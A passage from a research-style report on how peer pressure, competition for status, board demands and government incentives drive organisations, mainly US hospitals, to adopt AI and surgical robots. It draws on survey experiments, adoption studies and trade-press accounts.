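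They also gave adopters with better reputations more weight by replacing the number of adopters with the sum of their reputations. At moderate levels of ambiguity, an innovation spread furthest when the organisations with the best reputations adopted first.

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson then added earlier adopters' results to the formula. The new term is (1 − A) times their average profit, and it takes effect after a delay. Greater ambiguity therefore increases the influence of the number of adopters and reduces the influence of their results. In the five-hospital example, suppose the first hospital loses 1.0 and everyone hears about it in the next round. That lowers the second hospital's total by 0.6 and stops the bandwagon at one adopter. If the news takes four rounds to arrive, four hospitals have already bought the tool. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson found that bandwagons can occur even when adopters'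 losses become known.

Early monitoring therefore helps other hospitals too, provided the hospital that does it publishes what it finds. The formula is limited as an explanation, though, because researchers can't observe A directly, and a large enough A predicts that almost any innovation will spread. The formula also gives the same answer whether firms feel pressure because they fear rivals or because they fear looking odd. Testing it requires evidence on whether firms change their plans when they learn that more peers have adopted.

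### Telling European firms about their competitors

*Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in late 2025 as part of a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The sample was 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries, and a senior executive usually answered for each firm. The researchers first asked what percentage of firms of similar size in the same sector had invested in AI by June 2025. Respondents gave one answer for their own country and another for Germany, France and Italy together.

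A randomly chosen half of the firms heard the actual percentages, which came from an earlier round of the survey. All the firms then said what share of competitors they expected to invest in AI over the next 12 months, and what share of their own investment they expected to go to AI. Because the halves were chosen at random, differences in needs or prices should not explain a difference between their answers.

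Most executives guessed too low, and the average guess about AI investment by similar firms in their own country was 14 percentage points below the true figure. Hearing that figure raised the share of domestic competitors they expected to invest in AI from 23.6% to 27.9%. It also raised the share of their own investment they planned to put into AI from 8.33% to 10.13%, an increase of about a fifth. The two halves of the sample had been almost equally likely to use AI before the message, which suggests that the random split worked.

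Baumann and colleagues then estimated how strongly firms respond when they expect more competitors to adopt AI. The message changed expectations most among firms whose guesses were furthest off, so the researchers compared informed and uninformed firms that had started with the same error. If information raises a firm's expectation by eight points and the share of investment it plans to devote to AI by six, the response is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Across the sample, a firm that expected one more percentage point of its domestic competitors to invest in AI planned to devote another 0.570 percentage points of its own investment to AI.

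The standard error is 0.167, so the true response could plausibly lie between about 0.24 and 0.90. The method also assumes that firms with different initial errors do not differ in other ways that affect how they react to the message.

Expectations about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect. The estimate was −0.224, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

These results fit a bandwagon better than a strict cascade, since firms responded to the number of adopters. They are hard to reconcile with a strict cascade because a firm that already knew of several adopters would then learn nothing from hearing of more. But the message mostly affected how much firms planned to spend. Three-quarters of uninformed firms already planned to invest in AI, and the estimated effect on whether a firm planned to invest at all was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

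### The Italian experiment

An overlapping team ran a similar experiment earlier in 2025, through a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 3,080 firms what share of similar companies used robots or AI, then told a random half the true figure. The Italian firms also guessed too low, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

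Informed firms were also more likely to plan on using robots, with 44.3% intending to do so by 2027, compared with 37.6% of uninformed firms. For each additional percentage point of adoption a firm expected among its competitors, it became 0.704 percentage points more likely to plan on using robots.

Information about peers' adoption raised the share of firms that intended to use predictive AI by 2.1 percentage points and lowered the share for generative AI by 0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest effects. For predictive AI, the data were compatible with an increase of up to 7.4 points, slightly more than the measured effect for robots.

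Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI had less room to grow because about half of the uninformed firms already planned to use each kind of AI. They also point out that most firms using AI did so experimentally or to a limited extent, whereas robots were an established technology that firms often used extensively. Learning that a competitor is trying out a chatbot may create less urgency than learning that it has automated a production line.

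The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain much of the contrast. The Italian firms heard a single figure for companies that used robots, AI or both, so they couldn't tell how many of their competitors used AI. They then said whether they would use AI, while the firms in the larger European experiment said how much of their investment would go to it. The European experiment also found no clear effect on whether firms planned to invest. Information about peers may therefore do more to increase spending on AI among firms that already want it than to persuade those that don't.

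### Learning or rivalry

Neither team could fully separate learning from rivalry. A firm that hears about its competitors' investment in AI may conclude that AI is more useful than it thought, or that it is about to lose customers. Either motive could also explain why European firms responded only to domestic competitors, since firms in the same country compete more directly and work under similar conditions.

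Both teams compared responses in more and less concentrated markets, because firms with many close competitors should respond more strongly if rivalry is the main motive. Baumann and colleagues estimated a response of 0.803 in less concentrated markets and 0.418 in more concentrated ones, which fits that idea. But the 0.803 is unreliable because the message did too little to separate domestic from foreign expectations in the less concentrated markets. In Italy, the response for robots was lower in less concentrated markets (0.567) than in more concentrated ones (0.734), although the difference was not statistically significant. Rivalry may matter, but these comparisons don't establish how much.

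Both experiments also measured what firms planned to do. A firm that plans to spend more on AI may later find it too expensive or change its mind. Some executives may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Cullen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such answers should have raised stated plans for AI as well as for robots.

These results may not apply to hospitals, utilities and airlines. The European sample came from construction, industry, trade and services, and more than half of its firms had fewer than 15 employees. Neither team analyzed safety-regulated firms separately or measured how carefully firms would test what they bought. The experiments provide evidence that news of peers' adoption can increase planned spending on AI, but not that it reduces validation.

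A study of parents separated the motives more fully. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, measured how much roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Parents who believed 80% of other teenagers used AI would pay over 60% more than those who believed 20% did. Information about other teenagers' use did not significantly change parents' opinion of the AI's quality, so the researchers attributed the effect mainly to social pressure.

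Bursztyn and colleagues also told parents about evidence that AI might harm teenagers' skills in the long run. This hardly changed what parents would pay, but it made them much more likely to support restrictions at school. A hospital board with lawyers and a safety committee is very different from parents buying a subscription. But if hospitals behaved similarly, publishing evidence of a tool's failures would prevent few purchases, while a rule requiring every hospital to test the tool could win support even from hospitals that had rushed to buy it.

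## What the spread of surgical robots shows about competition for status

Several teams of researchers have studied which US hospitals bought surgical robots and when. Their studies cover actual purchases, whereas the European and Italian experiments recorded what firms planned to do after hearing about their competitors. Hospitals bought these expensive, conspicuous machines in large numbers before anyone had shown that patients did better with them.

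A surgeon using a surgical robot sits at a console, often several feet from the patient, and controls robotic arms that hold the instruments. The robot doesn't learn from data or predict anything, so it isn't AI. But hospitals adopted it much as they have adopted some AI tools, quickly, on little evidence, and while watching one another.

### Fifteen years without a trial

The FDA approved Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot in July 2000. By 2015 more than half of the US hospitals that treat cancer patients had one, according to Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2021), in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*. Surgeons used it mainly for prostatectomy, the removal of a cancerous prostate. Open surgery had been the usual method for this operation, but by 2008 it was no longer the most common.

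The first randomised trial to compare robotic with open prostatectomy, published in 2016, detected no benefit from the robot. FDA approval had allowed Intuitive Surgical to sell the machine without establishing whether it was better than existing methods. Use of the robot also spread well beyond prostate surgery. *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, a study of Michigan hospitals, found little or no evidence that the robot was safer or more effective for many of the operations it covered. Surgeons could largely decide which operations to do with the robot.

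Insurance payments don't explain the rush either. A robot cost about $2 million, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid the same for keyhole surgery with or without one.

### The medical arms race

Economists use the term "medical arms race" for competition in which hospitals buy expensive equipment to win patients, whether or not the equipment improves care. This can happen because patients can't easily learn how often a hospital's operations go wrong, but they can see its advertisement for a robot and may take the machine as a sign of a good hospital. Referring doctors may think the same. Trainees want to learn on the newest equipment, and surgeons want to work where they can use it.

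Suppose two hospitals each perform 200 prostate operations a year and earn $8,000 on each, and a robot costs $400,000 a year to own. One hospital buys a robot and attracts 80 of the other's patients. It gains $640,000 of business a year, or $240,000 after paying for the robot. The other hospital then buys a robot and gets its 80 patients back. Both perform 200 operations a year again, but each is $400,000 a year worse off than before either bought one. Neither can safely give up its robot, because it would lose $640,000 of business to save $400,000.

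Paul Levy, then head of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, complained in his blog post *da Vinci Uncoded* (2007) that hospitals were buying the robot to protect their market position, without proof that it helped patients. The manufacturer was advertising examples of hospitals that had gained market share with it. One of Levy's leading doctors had warned him that without a robot the hospital's prostatectomy volume "would likely plummet by 2010", which would also damage its cancer departments and research.

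Some surgeons disagreed with Levy in the comments. Domenico Savatta, a urologist who had performed 238 robotic prostatectomies, reported less bleeding and a faster return of sexual function, and cited a comparison of one surgeon's open and robotic cases. Another commenter objected to judging the robot by a surgeon's first 30 operations, since the technique takes longer to learn. The objection is fair, because surgeons have to use a new technique for a while before anyone can test it properly. Levy answered that for more than $1 million he expected published evidence of an added benefit.

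In November 2008 Levy gave in. He explained in *Uncle!* (2008) that virtually all the academic medical centres in the Boston area, and many community hospitals, had bought a robot. Patients who were otherwise loyal to his hospital were going elsewhere for surgery. Prospective trainees and doctors the hospital wanted to hire thought its training programme was deficient without a robot. He wrote that "the decision was made for us" and made no claim about the machine's clinical value.

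Levy bought the robot because his rivals' robots were hurting his business. He did not conclude from their purchases that the robot worked, so this was not an information cascade. A trial showing no benefit would have changed his decision only if it had also changed the minds of patients, trainees and surgeons. This is one executive's account, and an executive who has just made an expensive purchase may like to blame the competition. But Levy had published his doubts 21 months earlier, which makes his account more credible.

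Hospital rankings may have added to the pressure. An anonymous reader of Levy's blog wrote that their hospital had bought a robot after learning that *U.S. News & World Report* counted having one when ranking hospitals in gynaecology.

### What hospitals gained from a robot

Horn and colleagues tested whether patients go to hospitals that buy surgical robots. They used Medicare records from 1998 to 2015 for 2,261 hospitals, about half of which acquired a robot. They compared the change in patient numbers after each hospital's purchase with the change over the same years at hospitals that had not bought one. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between hospitals, such as size, and of national trends, such as the growing preference for monitoring slow cancers instead of operating.

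Hospitals that bought a robot treated about 80% more prostate cancer patients than they otherwise would have and performed about twice as many prostatectomies. The effect grew over several years. It was small in absolute terms, at 7.6 extra prostatectomies a year for the average hospital, but this counts only older patients in traditional Medicare.

The researchers then repeated the analysis for whole regions and found a much smaller increase than at individual hospitals. They estimated that if every hospital in a region adopted a robot, prostatectomies there would increase by about 40%. Patients moving between hospitals would not change a region's total, so adoption seems to have led more people to have surgery as well as taking patients from competitors. The additional patients were about four years younger than the existing surgical patients and tended to be healthier, which is evidence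 against the worst fear, that hospitals were using the robots on frail people who could gain little. The records did not include the stage of the cancer, so some of the new patients may have had operations they didn't need.

Hospitals that bought the robot and those that did not had followed similar trends before the purchases, which supports the view that the purchases caused the later difference between them. The comparison could still mislead if a hospital hired a well-known urologist in the same year it bought the robot. A 2026 study, *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan*, also found that volume rose after adoption, but could not establish where the patients came from.

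Patients may be less attached to robots than these results suggest. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 patients at a Los Angeles medical centre. Most expected robotic surgery to be more accurate, yet 73% had no preference between robotic and non-robotic surgery if all else was equal. Only 6 of the 94 who answered yes or no had looked for a surgeon who used a robot. The centre had not publicised its spine robots, and publicity may matter a good deal. Watkins and colleagues cite a Swiss survey in which a live demonstration raised the share of people who preferred a hospital with a robot from 50.5% to 64.5%. Hospitals that advertise their robots may create some of the demand that other hospitals feel obliged to meet.

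### Whether one purchase leads to another

An arms race also requires hospitals to respond to each other. In *Are hospitals "keeping up with the Joneses"?*, Li, Gail and colleagues followed 554 hospitals in seven states from 2001 to 2008. By 2008, 134 of the hospitals had a robot. The researchers estimated how likely a hospital without a robot was to acquire one, depending on whether its nearest neighbour already had one, and allowed for teaching status, surgical volume, number of beds and urban location.

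A hospital's odds of acquiring a surgical robot were 1.71 times as high if the nearest hospital had one. This would raise a 5% chance of buying in a given year to about 8%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 2.72, so the true effect could have been slight or substantial. In a conference abstract, Li and colleagues (2013) called the effect "modest and sensitive to the definition of neighborhood". *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals* (Barbash, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) similarly found that between 2005 and 2009 hospitals were more likely to buy a robot if a larger share of the other hospitals in their area had one.

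Wright, Tergas and colleagues, in *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status*, measured overall competition between hospitals with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. Four hospitals of equal size give an index of 2,500 and ten give 1,000, so a lower index means more competition. The data covered 221,637 patients who had one of five operations at 1,370 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Prostatectomy patients in highly competitive markets were 2.64 times as likely to have robotic surgery as those in uncompetitive markets, and hysterectomy patients were 5.30 times as likely.

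The association disappeared when Wright and colleagues looked only at hospitals that had already performed robotic surgery. Competition therefore seems to affect whether a hospital buys a robot much more than how often its surgeons use it.

California's experience fits an arms race less well. Its hospitals bought 78 robotic systems between 2002 and 2011. Across 476 hospitals, the best predictor of a purchase was how much relevant surgery other hospitals in the market had performed the year before. Hospitals were 12 percentage points more likely to buy in markets where the others had performed the most surgery than in markets where they had performed none. Hospitals in less competitive markets, with a concentration index above 2,500, were 2 points *more* likely to buy. Big cities have many hospitals and many patients, so a study that doesn't fully separate the two may attribute some of the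 effect of demand to competition.

### Why Florida hospitals did the opposite

Kibler (2017), in *Testing the Medical Arms Race Hypothesis*, found that a Florida hospital was less likely to operate a robot if its neighbours did. Kibler's explanation is that each new provider makes it less profitable for the next to enter.

Differences in method could explain some of the conflict with the seven-state result. Li and colleagues modelled when hospitals bought a robot, while Kibler modelled whether hospitals operated one, given what their neighbours did. If a rival's robot leads a hospital to buy in 2006 instead of 2009, the first method detects the change, but a comparison of who owns robots in 2010 does not. The seven-state result also held under only some definitions of a neighbour. These differences could account for a finding of no effect, but they don't readily explain Kibler's negative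 one, which requires hospitals to have had some reason not to buy.

A small market could give a hospital a reason not to buy a robot. A reader of Levy's blog, whose hospital system was considering one, listed the costs as $1.65 million for the machine, $150,000 a year for maintenance and $2,250 in supplies per case. If the machine lasts seven years, the fixed costs are about $386,000 a year, or about $1,300 per operation for a hospital with 300 suitable patients a year and $7,700 for one with 50. Proto (2015) reported that when a competitor in Muskegon, Michigan, got a da Vinci, Mercy General Health Partners decided against buying one because it expected only 50 to 100 candidates a year.

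A neighbour's robot therefore puts a hospital without one at a greater disadvantage, but also leaves fewer patients to pay for another. The first effect should dominate in a large city, and the second in a small town or anywhere that already has plenty of robots. This explains the negative sign better than the difference in method does, and the importance of demand in California supports it. It is still a conjecture, since Florida has many older men and so is not an obvious place to run short of prostate patients. Running both models on the same hospitals and years would test it directly.

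### What carries over to AI

Ambient documentation, the software that drafts clinical notes, doesn't require a $2 million machine, so a small hospital has less reason to hold back as Mercy General did. Hospitals may also scrutinize the software less because its price is low. When a reader asked Levy what he would do if a donor paid for the robot, he replied that a donation could change the calculation considerably, since the results seemed no worse and doctors could learn the technique.

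Patients are unlikely to drive an arms race over AI in the same way. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administrative work. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a later experiment with 1,030 adults, reported in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*. They found that people would travel less far to see a doctor who used AI for diagnosis and treatment than one who never used it. Both experiments involved imaginary doctors and the effects were fairly small, but they suggest that AI makes a doctor less attractive to patients, whereas hospitals advertise surgical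 robots to attract them.

Levy's other two groups, trainees and recruits, may matter more. Robbie Freeman, Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, said that job candidates ask whether the health system offers ambient documentation, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Seeing promising returns in ambient documentation* (2026). In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI ROI*, Jason Hill of New Orleans-based Ochsner Health thought a young doctor choosing between two practices would probably pick the one with the software. He added that most health systems were adopting it without a clear financial return. Eric Boose of the Cleveland Clinic expects that the software will stop setting employers apart as physicians come to expect it, according to MedCity News' *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows* (2026).

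These are executives' impressions, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether ambient documentation helps hospitals hire. The nearest evidence is about retention. In *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) reported that 60% of users at the Cleveland Clinic agreed that the software made them more likely to remain in practice. The survey had no comparison group and asked about intentions, and some of the paper's authors work for the software's vendor. Hospital finance chiefs once believed that surgical robots similarly extended older surgeons' careers, according to an analyst's report quoted in *CFOs join surgeons in quest for robots* (2014), another post on Levy's blog.

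The pattern of adoption doesn't show whether hospitals adopt ambient AI to compete for status. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that adoption was more common where staff had heavier workloads, which suggests that need plays a part. Teaching hospitals, which were quicker to buy robots, were no more likely than others to have the software after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The researchers did not examine whether neighbouring hospitals had it. Repeating the seven-state robot study with ambient documentation would address that question.

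Ambient documentation has better evidence behind it than the surgical robot had at the same stage. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, includes two randomised trials, one of which found that the software significantly reduced physicians' task load. A lighter workload attracts clinicians to the software, but it is weak evidence that the notes are accurate. A hospital competing for staff therefore has a stronger reason to measure workload than to measure accuracy.

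Competition for patients and staff does even less to explain why hospitals adopt predictive AI, because few patients or job applicants know whether a hospital uses a model that predicts sepsis. If hospitals buy such models for status, they are more likely to be trying to impress their boards, lenders or the executives of other hospitals.

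## Pressure from boards, investors and governments

A hospital might buy a sepsis model because it believes its board wants one. By 2026 many boards did want AI, and the US government was urging hospitals to use more of it. A board can dismiss the chief executive and a government can change what it pays for, so their pressure is coercive in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, while rival hospitals can only set an example. Airlines and many utilities also answer to shareholders. Most US hospitals have no shareholders because they are non-profit or public, but they still answer to boards and lenders.

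### From a board's question to a deadline

Suppose a hospital's board asks what AI will save this year, and the chief executive promises a project that will pay for itself within 12 months. The chief information officer gets $2 million for software that should save $500,000 a month once every department uses it, so it needs four months of full use to cover its cost. Buying the software takes four months and connecting it to the hospital's records takes three, which leaves one month to test it on local patients and introduce it department by department. The London hospital that bought smart infusion pumps spent about 18 months on the drug library alone.

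The hospital in this example lost its time for validation as each person turned the demand into something the next person could act on, although nobody decided to skip validation. Other steps can suffer too. A target such as "AI in ten departments" makes hazard analysis harder, because the hazards depend on what each department does with the software. When the hospital chooses a product, it may be tempted to use the vendor's results from other hospitals instead of doing a local evaluation. If the budget ends at launch, there is no money for monitoring.

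Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, surveyed more than 60 technology leaders at medium and large health systems for *Beyond the pilot* (2026). In the survey, 74% said they needed a return within a year to justify an investment, while 38% did not expect one for at least 13 months. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the leaders needed a return sooner than they expected to get it. One unnamed executive said that procurement alone can take several months.

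On a scale of 1 to 10, 65% of these leaders rated the pressure to put AI into operation at 7 or higher. Qventus also asked whether they would wait 18 months for an AI feature from their record-system supplier or deploy a "proven" product from another company in three months with a guaranteed return. Only 22% would wait, compared with 52% in answer to a similar question in 2025. The wording favours the faster option because it assumes that the product works, and that option is the kind of product Qventus sells. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of health systems that lack a clear process for measuring AI's performance, a quarter in one place and 39% in another. Even at the lower figure, many executives would be unable to tell their boards whether a tool worked.

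### What chief executives say about their boards

Most surveys of boards come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with revenue of at least $100 million. About 60% of the chief executives agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation." The true share may be lower, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

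BCG asked chief executives and directors what percentage of a chief executive's performance evaluation "depends on consistently hitting AI ROI (return on investment) goals". Chief executives put it at 35% and directors at 27%. Chief executives may therefore feel more pressure than their boards intend. If so, a board could relieve some of it by telling executives how much time it will allow for testing.

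BCG also suggested that directors who know less about AI are more impatient for it, but the supporting chart covers only directors who called their own knowledge "uncertain". They made up 2% of the 274 directors, or five or six people.

Another poll, Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), covered 900 chief executives of large companies in eight countries. The Harris Poll conducted it for Dataiku, which sells AI software. In the United States, 72% of them said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Dataiku's announcement omits the wording of the questions and gives two different worldwide figures for the share under board pressure, 62% and 67%.

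The announcement also reports that the share of chief executives who think AI puts their job at risk rose from 74% to 80% in a year. But the earlier poll covered only Europe and the United States, according to Fortune (2025), so the rise may come from adding countries in Asia and the Middle East. Among US chief executives, the share rose only from 79% to 81%. Neither BCG nor Dataiku reported separate results for hospitals, utilities or airlines.

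### The rewards for following a fashion

These surveys measure how much pressure executives feel. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) used a sample of 100 of the largest US industrial companies to examine what companies and their leaders gained by adopting the popular management techniques of the early 1990s, including total quality management (TQM), self-managed teams and employee empowerment.

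Staw and Epstein measured adoption in two ways. They counted press articles that mentioned a company together with one of the techniques, and they used a list of companies with total quality management (TQM) compiled by two earlier researchers. One of those researchers had interviewed managers at 176 companies reputed to have TQM. The two rejected 53 of these companies, almost a third, because their efforts to introduce it were inadequate. Of Staw and Epstein's 100 companies, 36 were on the final list.

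Neither measure predicted better financial returns over three to five years, but reputation did improve. *Fortune* magazine surveys executives, directors and financial analysts each year about the companies they admire. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with TQM gained about 0.35 points more in this survey than others of similar size, financial performance and earlier reputation. This was a moderate gain, since the standard deviation across companies was 0.88 points. Companies linked with the techniques also got higher ratings for innovation and management quality, but not for financial soundness, which analysts can check in the accounts.

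Chief executives of companies linked with the techniques received larger salaries and bonuses, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for company size, performance and previous pay. In two of three analyses, press coverage predicted higher pay even after accounting for whether the company had introduced TQM. Long-term pay, such as share options, did not increase. Staw and Epstein's explanation is that such pay usually depends on meeting performance goals.

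A quality programme might reduce defects without visibly changing a huge company's profits, so financial returns are a crude test of it. An ambitious board might also pay its executives well and favour new techniques without one causing the other. Still, if boards treat AI as they treated TQM, an executive gets credit for an AI project when it becomes known. A local evaluation can delay or undermine that credit but does little to increase it. Tying more of an executive's pay to results measured over several years would give them more reason to run the evaluation.

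### Claims that run ahead of investment

If companies gain from being associated with AI, some will exaggerate how much they use. Ju (2026), in *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, sorted companies into ten bands relative to their peers, once by how much AI investment they described and once by how much they had actually made, estimated partly from their employees' AI skills. Overstatement is the first band minus the second, so a company in the ninth band for described investment and the fourth for actual investment would have an overstatement of five.

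Companies under more technological pressure from their peers overstated more. Ju used breakthroughs in AI to test whether the pressure was the cause, because breakthroughs raise it for reasons outside any one company's control. The companies that overstated most attracted more capital and seemed overvalued for a time. Over the next one to two years, their shares did worse than those of companies that reported accurately. They did not achieve better operating results or more AI innovation. *Caught up in the AI rat race*, which appears to be another version of the same study, adds that the effect disappeared where companies had strong reasons to hide their plans from competitors.

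Ju's measure compares companies with one another, so it would not detect exaggeration that was equally common everywhere. It may also be inaccurate for companies that, like most hospitals, buy AI instead of hiring people to build it. Overstatement would make an information cascade worse, because the cascade model assumes that each hospital sees correctly what earlier ones chose. If some of those hospitals only announced a tool, or tried it on one ward, later ones would be copying adoptions that hardly took place.

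Directors also hear about AI from people they know. *Alumni Networks, Board Characteristics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026) covers 579 Chinese listed companies in 2018. Companies were more likely to use AI if their chairs had attended the same universities as the chairs of other companies that used it. The association was not significant for ties between chairs in the same industry. If the ties do spread AI, chairs may be passing on general enthusiasm more than knowledge of how a particular tool performs in their business. The data come from one year, though, and the association may arise because graduates of leading universities run companies that can afford AI.

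*Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity, and Firm Idiosyncratic Risk* (Hudson and Morgan, 2026) examines company-specific risk rather than AI adoption. Exposure to AI and varied board connections were each associated with lower risk. In the industries most exposed to AI, however, companies whose boards had connections across industries had higher risk, so well-connected directors are not always an advantage when a company adopts AI.

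### Clinical leaders' complaints

In September 2026, chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major US health systems said that AI investment was outpacing strategic discipline and that the gap was growing (Dyrda, 2026, *Health systems invest billions in AI*). Two days later, Dyrda reported that clinical leaders had identified recurring mistakes in AI strategy that put patient safety and financial returns at risk (Dyrda, 2026, *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make*). These are opinions in the trade press, and clinical leaders may want more control over the money, but they also have to deal with any tool that doesn't work.

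Barry Stein, chief clinical innovation officer at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, thinks health care organisations need to join others in adopting AI, according to *AI Is Everywhere in Healthcare* (Wicklund, 2026). But of governing the technology he said, "We haven't been able to get our arms around it yet," and he thought this could be very dangerous.

Wicklund reported that more than 50 major hospitals and health systems appointed senior AI executives in 2025. Such an appointment may give a hospital someone who can insist on testing. It may also be the kind of formal structure Meyer and Rowan described, which reassures outsiders but leaves the work unchanged. Counting the purchases the new executive has stopped or postponed would be one way to tell.

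Some hospital leaders try to slow their boards down. In *Health systems urge realism as AI hype meets the C-suite* (Becker's Hospital Review), Alda Mizaku of Children's National in Washington, D.C., recommended starting with small pilots and expanding the successful ones. Another executive in the article prioritised projects with measurable returns in the short to medium term. This makes financial sense, but it favours tools that save money quickly over tools that might prevent deaths, whose benefit takes longer to measure.

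### The case for pressing executives

Directors have a duty to look after an organisation's money, and ignoring a useful technology can breach that duty. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) argues that this duty first pushes companies towards AI, and peers who adopt it then lower the cost everyone else has to match, until a board that refuses would be failing its owners. The argument has no measurements behind it and assumes that AI lowers costs. It applies less directly to non-profit hospitals, whose directors serve a mission instead of owners, and to utilities, which need a regulator's approval to recover their costs.

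Money still matters to non-profit hospitals. The average US hospital's margin fell from 7.0% in 2019 to 2.1% at the end of 2024, according to figures that Qventus cites. A hospital that loses money for long enough may close. But a thin margin is also a reason for caution. James Whitfill of HonorHealth, an Arizona health system, told Qventus that one wrong bet on a technology can wipe out the margin.

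Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a sepsis model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one saves ten lives a year at a hospital, and a bad one causes four more deaths a year because nurses rely on it and miss patients they would otherwise have noticed. The hospital plans to use it for five years.

| What the hospital does | If the model is good | If the model is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
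| Adopts at once and never checks | 50 lives saved | 20 lives lost | 15 saved |
| Tests for six months, then adopts only a good model | 45 lives saved | None lost | 22.5 saved |
| Adopts at once, monitors and drops a bad model after six months | 50 lives saved | 2 lives lost | 24 saved |

An impatient board can therefore be right if the hospital monitors the model. Without monitoring, adopting at once is the worst of the three choices. The example favors adopting at once with monitoring, because it assumes that monitoring detects a bad model as reliably as a test does and that the hospital will then drop the model. An executive who has promised the board results may be slow to drop it. Testing before launch also protects patients from the worse care they would receive while the hospital discovered that a model was bad.

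### How the US government paid for electronic records

In 2008 about 9% of US hospitals had even a basic electronic health record. The following year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which authorised payments from Medicare and from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to hospitals and doctors who made "meaningful use" of certified record software. For most hospitals, the first year's Medicare payment was

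($2 million + $200 × the number of discharges from the 1,150th to the 23,000th) × Medicare's share of the hospital's patients.

The payment then fell to three-quarters, half and a quarter of that amount over the next three years. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a Medicare share of 40% would have received about $1.5 million in the first year and $3.8 million in all. If it first qualified in 2014 instead of 2013, it lost the full first-year payment of $1.5 million. From 2015 Medicare also gave smaller annual payment increases to hospitals that had not qualified. The schedule gave hospitals a financial deadline for adopting the software, although the government never ordered them to buy it.

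By 2015, 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared hospitals eligible for the subsidies with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. After the payments began, annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones. The subsidies therefore seem to have added about eight points a year, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

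Hospitals could receive HITECH money only if they used certified software, which had to pass a test. This gave suppliers a strong reason to pass the test, but not necessarily to make good software. The Department of Justice alleged that one supplier, eClinicalWorks, had typed the 16 drug codes needed for the test directly into its software instead of making it able to look up any code. The company settled for $155 million in 2017, without a finding of liability. A hospital that relied on the certificate could not have discovered such a problem without trying other drugs.

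### How the US government promotes clinical AI

Generative AI has spread quickly through hospitals without any comparable subsidy, but the government is still trying to speed it up. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It said health care was especially slow to adopt AI because of distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

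The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in December 2025 with its own plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which puts governance, risk management and public trust ahead of shared data and computing resources. Lawyers writing for Health Law Advisor nevertheless identified accelerating the use of AI as its guiding principle, and cited a statement by the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, that the department had taken the first steps to be "all in" on AI. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, noted that for the first time a single approach would cover every division of the department. Those divisions include the FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which decides what public insurance pays for.

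Later that month HHS asked the public how it could use its powers over regulation, payment and research funding to increase AI adoption in clinical care. HHS sought a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive, and secure approach", as quoted in Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public*. The request drew more than 7,000 comments, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*.

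HHS had asked how to speed up AI adoption. At an event in June 2026, HHS officials said commenters wanted the department to coordinate its agencies, support hospitals in introducing and governing AI, and help them evaluate tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

The federal government has begun to fund clinical AI. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M*, reported that in September 2026 ARPA-H, the department's agency for ambitious health research, awarded UpDoc up to $9.2 million to build an FDA-authorised AI agent that manages heart failure autonomously. The same month, Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*, described clinical AI as a top strategic priority for CMS. Reimbursement could matter far more than research grants. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*,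 reported in December that guaranteed reimbursement could increase adoption of AI-enabled devices and change how care is delivered.

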